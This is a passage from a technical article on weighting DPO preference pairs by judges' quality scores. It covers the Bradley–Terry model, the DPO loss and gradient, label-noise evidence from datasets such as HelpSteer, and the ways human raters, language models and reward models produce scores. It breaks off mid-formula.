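# Weighting preference pairs by quality scores

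## Preference pairs and the training step that uses them

Weighting preference pairs by quality scores is a family of techniques for training language models on comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred. Standard training gives a pair in which one response is plainly better the same weight as a pair in which the labeller chose almost at random. The weighting techniques add a judge, separate from the model being trained, that gives each response a numerical quality score. The judge may be a panel of human raters, a language model or a reward model (a network trained to predict which responses people prefer). The difference between the two scores determines how strongly the pair affects the model.

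Developers use preference pairs in post-training, the phase that shapes a language model into an assistant after it has learned to predict text. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists three typical post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers; Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage; and reinforcement learning itself. DPO dates from 2023, but recent recipes still include it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, puts it fourth among five post-training stages, after reinforcement learning, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) puts it after supervised fine-tuning. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the last stage for both the instruction-following and the reasoning models is an online version of DPO, in which the model generates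 fresh pairs as it trains.

### Where pairs come from

The original method, described by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is to sample two answers to the same prompt from a fine-tuned model and ask a person which is better. Labellers often also record how much better it is. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint. He notes that the projects using the eight-point scale reduced the answers to a plain yes or no before training. This discarded the information about how much better the winner was.

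According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO are now labelled by a language model. UltraFeedback was the first of these. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) report that it has 63,967 prompts with four responses each, drawn from a pool of seventeen models, and that GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects and from 1 to 10 overall. To make pairs for DPO, Tsai and colleagues took responses that averaged 5 across the four aspects as preferred, and matched each with any response to the same prompt that averaged at least two points less. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes the Arabic-centred models of the same name, reports over 200,000 pairs, for which a frontier model criticised the trained model's own answer and supplied a preferred one.

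Some preference pairs can be built without a judge. In the coding experiments in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the preferred program passed an execution check and the dispreferred one failed at least one unit test. *Olmo 3* (2025) paired reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same series, on the assumption that the larger model's was better.

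"Preferred" only ever means better than the other response in the pair. Both may be wrong, or both excellent.

### From a difference in quality to a probability

DPO needs a rule that connects quality to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

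$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that the response with the higher reward wins depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when they differ by 1, 0.88 when they differ by 2 and 0.98 when they differ by 4. Even if no one is careless, the response with the lower reward wins about 27 times in 100 when the difference is 1.

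Two limits of the model matter later. First, its rewards are in units of log-odds, unlike a judge's points, so a two-point gap on a ten-point rubric shouldn't be assumed to mean a preference probability of 0.88 unless somebody has checked. Second, the model gives each response a single number, so no set of rewards can fit cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Tsai and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of standard DPO.

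### The DPO loss

The language model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. Like older reinforcement-learning methods, DPO aims to raise the reward of the policy's responses while penalizing drift from the reference model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy. Let $d(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response: its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Then

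$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[d(y) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the model margin. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the dispreferred one, and the log-ratios now taken for the policy in training,

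$$m = \beta\,\big[d(y_w) - d(y_l)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m),$$

and training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The margin measures how far the policy, relative to the reference model, has come to favour the preferred response.

As an invented example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −80 to −72 and lowers that of the dispreferred one from −75 to −87. The changes are +8 and −12, so the margin is 0.1 × (8 + 12) = 2. The margin would also be 2 if the preferred response's log-probability fell by 5 and the dispreferred one's fell by 25. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, the loss does not require the preferred response to become more likely. Lambert adds that in practice DPO tends to lower the probabilities of both responses.

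### The gradient, with numbers

The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, which gives the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely. The gradient factor $\sigma(-m)$, a number between 0 and 1, scales the pair's update in that direction. The values below come from the formulas.

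| Model margin | Probability σ(m) | Loss | Gradient factor σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At the first step the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero, and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. A pair that a judge scored 9 against 2 gets the same factor as one scored 6 against 5.9, because the formula doesn't use the scores. The full gradients can still differ in size, since the bracket depends on the two texts. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked a consequence of this on a four-billion-parameter model. If every margin starts at zero, the first gradient should be exactly proportional to $\beta$. In his logs, the ratio of that gradient to $\beta$ stayed constant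 to within about 2% while $\beta$ varied twentyfold.

After that, the factor changes as the policy changes. Once a pair reaches a margin of 2, its factor has fallen to 0.12, less than a quarter of its starting value. The factors are also equal across pairs only briefly. A pair first used at step 500 may already have a margin, because training on earlier pairs can affect how the policy scores later ones.

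*MINT* (2026) reports a training run on 1,956 pairs of emotional-support replies with an older model, Llama-3.1-8B. The validation loss began at 0.69, the value in the table for a margin of zero, and fell to 0.34 while the mean margin rose to about 1.8. A pair with a margin of exactly 1.8 would have a loss of only 0.15, so the margins were probably spread widely. The policy ordered about 84% of held-out pairs correctly. The rest, roughly one in six, had factors above 0.5.

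The gradient factor in DPO varies from pair to pair, but it depends only on how the current policy ranks the two responses, not on how much better the preferred response is. Rafailov and colleagues are therefore right to call it a per-example weight, and Lambert is also right that DPO gives every pair equal weight, since the factor ignores the size of the quality difference. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving the factor out could make a model degenerate into useless text.

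### Adding a pair weight

The remedy is a non-negative number $w$ in front of the loss, the pair weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\,w\,\log\sigma(m), \qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_w = -\,w\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

A pair's weight scales its contribution to the gradient without changing the direction. A weight of 0 removes the pair, and a weight of 2 amounts to having it in the dataset twice. Suppose a clear pair gets a weight of 1 and a doubtful one 0.2. Each pair's gradient is scaled by $w\,\sigma(-m)$, where $w$ is its weight and $m$ is its margin. At the first step both margins are 0, so the scaling factors are 0.5 and 0.1. Later, when the clear pair has reached a margin of 2 and the doubtful one is still at 0, the factors are 0.12 and 0.10. The gap narrows because the policy has learned the clear pair,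 which shrinks DPO's own factor, $\sigma(-m)$, while the weights stay fixed.

Weighting a preference pair does not change the training target, whereas soft labels and offsets do. For any weight $w$ above zero, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* likewise observes that the weights in an earlier method, WPO, change the relative contribution of the pairs but keep DPO's objective. WPO computes its weights from the policy, so it has to block the gradient from flowing through them; otherwise the model could lower its loss by shrinking the weights. A weight computed from a judge's scores, such as the sigmoid of the score gap in Uni-DPO, is constant with respect to the policy and needs no such precaution.

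Only the relative sizes of the weights distinguish one pair from another. Halving all the weights halves every gradient, which under plain gradient descent is the same as halving the learning rate. Kruzhilov makes this argument about the $\beta$ in front of the gradient, and it applies equally to $w$. He adds that adaptive optimizers, which rescale each step, partly hide the effect.

### Score gap and model margin

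The score gap is the preferred response's quality score minus the dispreferred one's. It is easy to confuse with the model margin because both are differences between the same two responses and people call both "reward differences".

The gap comes from the judge's scores, is measured on the judge's scale, and stays fixed once the pair is scored. The margin comes from the policy, starts at zero and changes with every update. Tsai and colleagues, working on a relative of DPO, write the margin as a difference in the policy's implicit rewards and the gap as a target difference from a preference function outside the policy. A pair can have any combination of the two. If the gap is large and the margin small, one answer is clearly better according to the judge, but the policy has not yet learned this. The policy can also develop a large margin between two answers that the judge scored almost the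 same. Plain DPO takes only the margin into account, and a score-based pair weight adds the gap.

The gap can be negative when a person chose the preferred response and a model supplied the scores, because the two may disagree. This cannot happen if the judge's own scores determined which response was preferred.

### Three kinds of noisy pair

A noisy pair is one whose label has a substantial probability of being wrong or nearly random. This definition covers three situations, and a judge's score helps more in some than in others.

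In the simplest case, the label is reversed, so it names the worse response. This can happen because a labeller misread the question or clicked the wrong button, or because a model acting as labeller accepted a confidently stated mistake. The probability that a pair's label is reversed is called its flip probability. According to Lambert's summary, conservative DPO, a variant of DPO, assumes that a set percentage of the labels are wrong, but it does not identify which ones. A competent judge can help identify them, because a strongly negative score gap suggests that a particular pair's label is reversed. Reversals should be rare where a program checks the answers, as in the coding pairs of Cai and colleagues.

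A forced choice between equally good completions is different because neither label is right. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so a labeller who sees no difference must still pick a side. Lambert reproduces an example from his own use of ChatGPT, which asked him to choose between two completions with nearly the same content. In such cases, the flip probability is 0.5 whatever the labeller does, and a good judge should report a score gap near zero. Interfaces that let labellers mark a tie avoid the problem.

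Reasonable people also differ on some pairs. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish by two different chatbots, one in regular rhyming couplets and the other looser. If 60 readers in 100 prefer the first, a label for the second is a minority view, but it accurately records what that reader liked. Bradley–Terry gives a probability of 0.5 both when readers with strong preferences split evenly and when readers who see no difference are forced to choose. The score gap is not much of a guide either, because a judge with settled tastes may give one of the poems a clear lead, which would make the pair look reliable.

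## Why noisy pairs should move the model less

When two responses are close in quality, people find it hard to tell which is better, so they mislabel such pairs more often. A wrong label makes DPO favour the worse response. Weighting pairs by score gap is meant to make those with less reliable labels move the policy less. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) give this reason for the weight in *Uni-DPO*, arguing that a large gap reflects a confident preference and a small one reflects ambiguity that training should filter out. The argument is plausible, but establishing that people mislabel close pairs more often isn't enough to show that those pairs should get less weight.

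### From a flip probability to a weight

Take a pair at the start of training, when its margin is zero, and let $u$ be the update that DPO makes with the label as given. If the label points the wrong way, the correct update was $-u$, because at a margin of zero swapping the two responses only reverses the sign. With flip probability $e$, the expected correct update is

$$(1-e)\,u + e\,(-u) = (1-2e)\,u.$$

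The weight $1-2e$ also minimizes the expected squared error between the update and the correct one, which for a weight $w$ is proportional to $w^2 - 2w(1-2e) + 1$. A label that is certainly right gets a weight of 1, a label with a one-in-four chance of being wrong gets 0.5, and a label that is equally likely to be right or wrong gets 0. When the flip probability is above 0.5, the weight is negative because the label is more likely reversed than not.

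The derivation is exact only at a margin of zero. At other margins, the two possible updates differ in size, and the exact answer is a soft label (a target probability between 0 and 1) rather than a fixed weight.

The case for smaller steps also depends on the flip probability varying between pairs, because label noise alone doesn't justify them. If every label had a flip probability of 0.2, every weight would be 0.6 and training would only be slower. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies this case of a single flip rate and divides by $1-2e$ instead of multiplying by it, so that the average update from noisy labels matches the update from clean ones. At a flip rate of 0.2 and a margin of zero, the resulting gradient factor is 0.83, against 0.5 for plain DPO.

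The Bradley–Terry model links those differences to quality. If the true rewards differ by $d$, the response with the lower reward wins with probability $e = 1/(1+\exp(d))$, so the weight $1-2e$ equals $\tanh(d/2)$. The values below come from these formulas.

| True reward gap d | Flip probability e | Weight 1 − 2e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

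The weight triples between gaps of 0.5 and 2, then flattens. These gaps are in log-odds, not a judge's points.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) derive the same expression for $e$ differently in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. In their derivation, $e$ is the lowest achievable error rate when judging from a single label whether it was reversed, given the true gap and even prior odds. At a gap of 0.5, even an ideal detector would be wrong 38% of the time.

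### Evidence that small gaps are noisier

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open models, gives some early figures. Annotators chose the better of two responses and graded how much better it was. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and measured how often each agreed with the annotators on held-out pairs of the same type.

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model, accuracy | Safety model, accuracy |
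|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

These figures give an upper bound on the flip probability. If labels err at random, no model can predict them more often than they are right, so at most about 19% of the "significantly better" helpfulness labels were wrong. For the lowest grade the bound is 45%, so those labels may have been nearly random, or the reward model may have missed differences that the annotators saw. *Llama 2* also reports that annotators agreed with each other more often on distinct pairs, which suggests that label noise explains at least part of the reward model's lower accuracy on the lowest grade.

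NVIDIA collected three to five independent labels for each pair in its HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, so disagreement between annotators can be measured directly. Annotators could call either response slightly better, better or much better, but couldn't declare a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large disagreements more. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were more than two points apart. They then removed pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, which raised kappa to 0.878. In a typical pair of this kind, two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the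 other.

The same paper also tests a gentler alternative to dropping pairs, a scaled Bradley–Terry loss that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference.

The dataset also gives a reason not to treat a small gap as no preference. The annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When both responses had the same rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

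The successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 pairs and a kappa of 0.890. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) again kept the three labels that agreed most and excluded pairs on which those three were more than two points apart. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used the dataset to test whether annotators are more likely to agree with a strong preference than a weak one. They held out one annotator at a time, kept the cases where the others agreed on a direction, and checked whether the held-out annotator agreed too. The held-out annotator did so in 96.35% of cases when the others' preference was weak and in 100% when it was moderate or strong.

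This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter nearly guarantees the result. If two of the three remaining annotators chose "better", scored as 2, the filter removes the pair when the third label is below 0. Since 0 was not an option, the third annotator in any pair that remains must agree. A pair with a disagreement can pass the filter only if two annotators slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the 100% figures do not imply universal agreement.

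Asking the same person twice is a cleaner test because it removes differences in taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use personal information, ten participants repeated 75 judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". If every choice were an independent draw with flip probability $e$, two choices would match with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, so $e$ would be about 0.15 for the strong preferences and 0.29 for the slight ones, with corresponding weights of 0.69 and 0.41. These flip probabilities are probably too high, because they count a switch to a tie as a flip. With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due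 to chance.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in expert judgments of long answers. Agreement was substantially higher for three systems that clearly differed in quality than for all six, several of which were close in quality.

Low agreement doesn't always mean error, however. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones of similar quality, and agreement was barely above chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070, where 0 is chance). One annotator favoured the reasoning models in 70–80% of comparisons on most dimensions, while another chose them only 36.7% of the time overall. Statistical models fitted separately to each annotator's choices suggested that the readers valued different qualities rather than making random mistakes. A pair that readers disagree on should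 still get little weight if the policy is meant to please the average reader, because one label carries little information about the average, but that label may be perfectly good for a policy meant to suit the reader who gave it.

The evidence supports the claim that labels are less reliable when the gap in quality scores is small. It is much less clear how quickly reliability falls as the gap shrinks, and the weight for each pair depends on that rate.

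### Near-ties can be the most informative pairs

Under Bradley–Terry, labels that favor the lower-reward response are informative, although the argument so far has treated them all as damage. If the true reward gap is 0.5, the better response should lose about 38 times in 100, and the frequency of those losses distinguishes a gap of 0.5 from a gap of 4. Removing them makes the gap look larger than it is.

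Plain DPO fits this model by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing which pairs to label, gives the relevant theory for a linear Bradley–Terry model. In large samples the estimate is approximately normal, and its covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. Each pair contributes

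$$p(1-p)\,\big(\phi_1-\phi_2\big)\big(\phi_1-\phi_2\big)^{\!\top},$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the feature vectors of the two responses and $p$ is the probability that the first one wins. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the odds are even. It is 0.235 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, thirteen times smaller. For a given difference in features, then, near-ties carry the most information per label, and they are the pairs that $1-2e$ weights least.

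If Bradley–Terry holds exactly, no set of weights can give a more precise estimate than the unweighted fit in large samples. For example, assume the four gaps in the flip-probability table are equally common, and the only unknown is the effect of one feature, which differs by the same amount in every pair. Weighting by $1-2e$ then raises the variance of the estimate by about 23%, so the weighted fit needs about 23% more labels to reach the same precision. I would not expect that exact figure in a real training run, but the direction of the effect follows from the theory.

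The objection is weaker when two responses are nearly identical, because their features are nearly identical too and their label carries little information, no matter how even the odds are. If the responses differ in a single feature and the gap is proportional to that difference, the information peaks at a gap of about 2.4 and is roughly a seventh of that peak at a gap of 0.5. The unweighted fit is still the most efficient, because DPO's gradient already grows with the difference between the responses.

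Genuine mistakes, over and above the randomness in Bradley–Terry, also partly cancel in a large dataset, since correct labels on similar pairs outnumber the wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound for their corrected loss, assuming a simple log-linear policy and an initial model that covers the feature space well. With flip rate $\varepsilon$, $k$ parameters and $n$ pairs, the shortfall from the best policy is of order

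$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

Under this bound, training needs about 2.8 times as many pairs to do as well as with clean labels when the flip rate is 0.2, and 25 times as many when it is 0.4. The shortfall still goes to zero as the dataset grows.

Plain DPO lacks the correction, so the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose that 20% of labels flip at random. A response that should win 88 times in 100, at a gap of 2, now wins 73 times, and the fit treats the gap as about 1. The two responses stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks. Clear pairs lose the largest share of their gap. A gap of 4 shrinks to about 1.3, a loss of two thirds, while a gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3. Errors that are equally likely in all pairs therefore don't justify giving near-ties less weight.

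### What makes weighting worthwhile

Weighting can win if small gaps produce more mistakes than Bradley–Terry already predicts, or if the data are too scarce for mistakes to cancel.

Suppose labellers only glance at close pairs and guess on half of them. At a true gap of 0.5, the better response then wins 56% of the time instead of 62%, so the fitted gap is about 0.25. More data won't help, because the new labels contain the same share of guesses. Giving these pairs a lower weight limits the distortion but doesn't remove it.

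The formula $1-2e$ gives a sensible weight here if $e$ includes only label errors beyond the randomness Bradley–Terry already predicts. Half the labels are guesses and half the guesses are wrong, so $e$ is 0.25 and the weight is 0.5, close to the statistically best value for a near-tie. The table would give the same pair a weight of 0.24 even with no guessing, which counts the ordinary randomness twice, since the DPO loss already allows for it.

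HelpSteer2-Preference contains a hint that such excess mistakes exist. Its annotators leaned towards the response they saw second, although the order doesn't itself affect quality. The shares that Wang and colleagues report imply that the second response won about 56% of the "slightly better" labels but only 52% of the stronger ones. Another possible explanation, which they note, is that stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

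Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a general model of inattentive labellers. It multiplies the true gap by an attention factor $a$ before applying Bradley–Terry, which changes the information in one label about the gap from $p(1-p)$ to $a^2p(1-p)$. Halving a labeller's attention leaves about a quarter of the information in a near-tie. At zero attention, the labels split evenly and carry no information about the gap. Near-ties are therefore the most informative pairs only if the labellers examined them properly.

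Attention and skill also differ between people. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 participants, who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope relating the true gap to the log-odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. At a gap of one unit, those slopes imply flip probabilities of 0.39 and 0.06, and weights of 0.22 and 0.87. Judging angles is very different from judging prose, but the spread shows that a single conversion from gap to weight could fit individual labellers badly.

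An even split can also hide a large difference that most labellers missed, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close from those where the difference is hidden, and argues that subtle misalignment falls in the second group. The score gap is a poor guide to how reliable those labels are. If the judge also misses the error, the gap is small and the pair loses influence, even though it may be one of the most important in the dataset. If the judge catches the error, the gap is large, but the human label is still close to random. The weighting rule then has to use the sign of the gap, or it will give full weight to many wrong labels.

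The other condition is that labels are scarce. Xing's lower bound for finding the better of two responses with at most a 5% chance of error is 14 labels when the gap is 0.5, and 53 if attention is halved. Preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, as Khorasani and colleagues point out. Mistakes then have to cancel across similar pairs, but in a small dataset an unusual pair may have no similar ones, so what the policy learns about it depends on a single label. The derivation of $1-2e$ describes this situation, and here it makes sense for $e$ to include the ordinary Bradley–Terry randomness too.

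### Two meanings of "conservative"

People call a training method conservative if it takes smaller steps on doubtful evidence or if it keeps the policy close to the reference model, but these are separate properties.

Conservative DPO, named for its caution about evidence, assumes a single flip rate $\varepsilon$ and mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the reversed one. As Chowdhury and colleagues write it, its gradient factor is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m)$. When the margin $m$ is zero, this equals $(1-2\varepsilon)/2$, which is DPO's factor of 0.5 multiplied by the weight $1-2\varepsilon$ derived above.

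$\beta$ controls how close the policy stays to the reference model. In the problem that DPO solves, a very large $\beta$ makes the best policy identical to the reference model, while a $\beta$ near zero puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward. To reach a margin of 2, the difference between the two log-ratios has to be 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. The same $\beta$ applies to every pair, whether the preference is clear or doubtful.

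Down-weighting doubtful pairs and raising $\beta$ are different kinds of caution, and neither can replace the other. A pair weight of 0.2 slows learning from a doubtful pair, but with enough passes over the data the policy can still move far from the reference model. Raising $\beta$ to guard against bad labels also restricts what the policy can learn from good ones. A developer who discards every doubtful pair and trains for a long time on the clear ones with a small $\beta$ is careful about evidence but lets the policy drift far from its starting point.

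## Getting a quality score for each response

Weighting a pair by its score gap requires a judge to score both responses, or at least to estimate the gap between them. The choice of judge affects the weights as well as the cost, because every judge has its own scale, and the same pair can get a large weight with one judge and a small weight with another.

### Human ratings of preference strength

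Annotators can grade how strongly they prefer one response to the other, which gives the score gap directly without scoring either response. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues also asked for a justification of one or two sentences. They kept three labels per pair, more than 121,000 in total. Over 6,400 annotators took part. Judging science and technology prompts required a relevant degree, and judging code required work experience in software engineering. Human annotation like this costs far more than using an automated judge.

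Even so, the annotators didn't share a common scale. The general, science and coding labels, supplied by the vendor Scale AI, cluster around −2 and 2, while the multilingual labels, supplied by another vendor, Translated, cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses differed less. If the first explanation is right, weights based on the raw numbers favour Scale AI's pairs only because of how its annotators were trained. Standardising each vendor's labels would fix that, but it would erase a real difference if the second explanation is right.

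### Language models that score one response at a time

It is much cheaper to show a language model the prompt and one response and ask for a score. Peng and colleagues used several language models as judges in their experiments with Uni-DPO. For the first version of their text data, they took the GPT-4 scores that come with UltraFeedback, at no extra cost. For the second, they asked GPT-4o for new scores, with one call per response, using a public prompt from the FastChat toolkit. Under this prompt, the model is asked to discuss the response's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then give an overall score from 1 to 10.

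UltraFeedback's scores contain GPT-4's mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was 86.0% accurate on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two responses. Its true accuracy may be lower, because GPT-4 helped to determine the correct answers for some of RewardBench's prompts. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own responses. RewardBench tests only which response the judge picks, so it can't show whether a three-point gap in scores is more reliable than a one-point gap.

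### Reward models and step-by-step graders

A reward model returns a number without writing an explanation first. ArmoRM, a reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, also supplied scores for Uni-DPO. It rates helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and its official script combines these ratings into one score. That score has no fixed range, so Peng and colleagues subtracted the dataset mean, divided by the standard deviation, and converted the result $z$ to a score of $10\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. An average response gets 5, a response one standard deviation above average gets 8.4, and a response two above gets 9.8.

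Cheaper judges did fairly well in a test on the 2024 model Llama-3-8B. Peng and colleagues measured win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. For the base model, the win rate was 24.2% with scores from the open Qwen2.5-72B and 23.9% with GPT-4's scores. For the instruction-tuned model, it was 37.5% with ArmoRM's scores and 40.6% with GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o also judged the benchmark, which may have helped the run that used its scores. The base-model result is weak evidence that the choice of judge doesn't matter, because removing the quality weight altogether lowered the win rate only to 22.8%, so the test could hardly have detected a worse judge.

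In mathematics, a program can check the judge's scores by comparing final answers with known ones. Peng and colleagues took 20,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection and sampled eight solutions to each from the model they were about to train. A rule-based classifier marked each solution right or wrong. They then got quality scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, which grades a solution step by step. They dropped problems with no correct solution and kept a pair only if the preferred solution was correct and scored higher than the dispreferred one. The classifier catches wrong answers that follow plausible steps, and the reward model can give a low score to a right answer reached through faulty steps.

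When each step of a response is graded separately, the developer has to decide how to combine the grades into one score. Suppose a solution has ten steps graded 0.95 and one graded 0.1. The mean is 0.87, the minimum is 0.1 and the product is 0.06. The mean stays high even though the low-graded step may invalidate the whole solution.

### Comparing two responses

When a language model scores responses in separate calls, its scale can shift from one call to the next. Comparing two responses in the same call avoids this problem. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses both methods to rate options such as films and moral choices on qualities such as emotional depth. It doesn't rate responses for DPO, but the same procedure can be used for that.

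For each quality, Wojtowicz and colleagues had a judge make about 30 comparisons per option. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and they kept only the verdicts that agreed. A "negligible" difference counted as half a win for each side. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to find the scores that best explained the wins and losses. The simpler method was to ask the judge once per option for a whole number from 0 to 5. They report that comparisons consistently gave better ratings but took about 30 times as many calls. For 300 actions rated on ten qualities, that is roughly 90,000 calls instead of 3,000.

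Preference data needs fewer comparisons because only responses to the same prompt have to be compared. Four responses form six pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 12 calls, while scoring each response separately takes 4. For all of UltraFeedback's prompts, that is about 768,000 calls instead of 256,000. But judging a pair once in each order reveals little about how much better one response is than the other, and repeating the comparisons multiplies the number of calls again.

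The fit gives the gaps between scores in log-odds. With only two responses, the gap is the log-odds of the judge's win rate. Six wins in ten give a gap of 0.41 and nine in ten give 2.2, but ten in ten give an infinite gap, so the fit needs a cap or a prior. The gap reflects the odds that the judge will repeat its verdict, which may be very different from the odds that people agree with it. For example, a judge that always picked the longer response would produce enormous gaps even if people often disagreed with its choices.

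Dropping the verdicts that change with the order makes gaps larger too. Suppose a judge compares two responses ten times, each time in both orders. It picks A in both orders four times, picks B in both orders once, and contradicts itself five times. If the developer drops the contradictions, A wins 80% of the time and the gap is 1.39. If the developer counts them as ties, A gets 65% and the gap is 0.62. For weighting, counting them as ties seems better to me, because a verdict that changes with the order is good evidence that the pair is close.

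### Coarse scales, ties and averages

Whole-number scores erase some differences and exaggerate others. If a judge's underlying assessments are 6.6 and 7.4, both round to 7, but 7.4 and 7.6 round to 7 and 8. Two responses that tie on a coarse scale may therefore still differ in quality, as the HelpSteer2 ratings showed.

Averaging several judgments gives a finer scale if the average isn't rounded. Wang and colleagues drop pairs with labels such as 1, 1 and −1 from reward-model training because the average rounds to 0, but a weighting method could use the unrounded 0.33 as a small gap in quality.

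Averages over different aspects need more care. The average of UltraFeedback's four aspect ratings changes in steps of 0.25, but a response rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 has the same average as one rated 4 on every aspect. If the 1 is for truthfulness, the gap of zero between them hides a serious fault. The gaps also depend on whether a developer uses these averages or UltraFeedback's overall scores, which are on a different scale.

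### A utility score with three components

Some judges also decide how much each aspect should count. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, scored 3,600 solutions to 450 mathematics problems this way. Their judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, rates each solution from 0 to 1 on correctness, step efficiency and coherence, and also supplies a weight for each component. With $s_c$ for the ratings and $w_c$ for these weights, the utility is

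$$U(x,y)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} w_c\,s_c(x,y),$$

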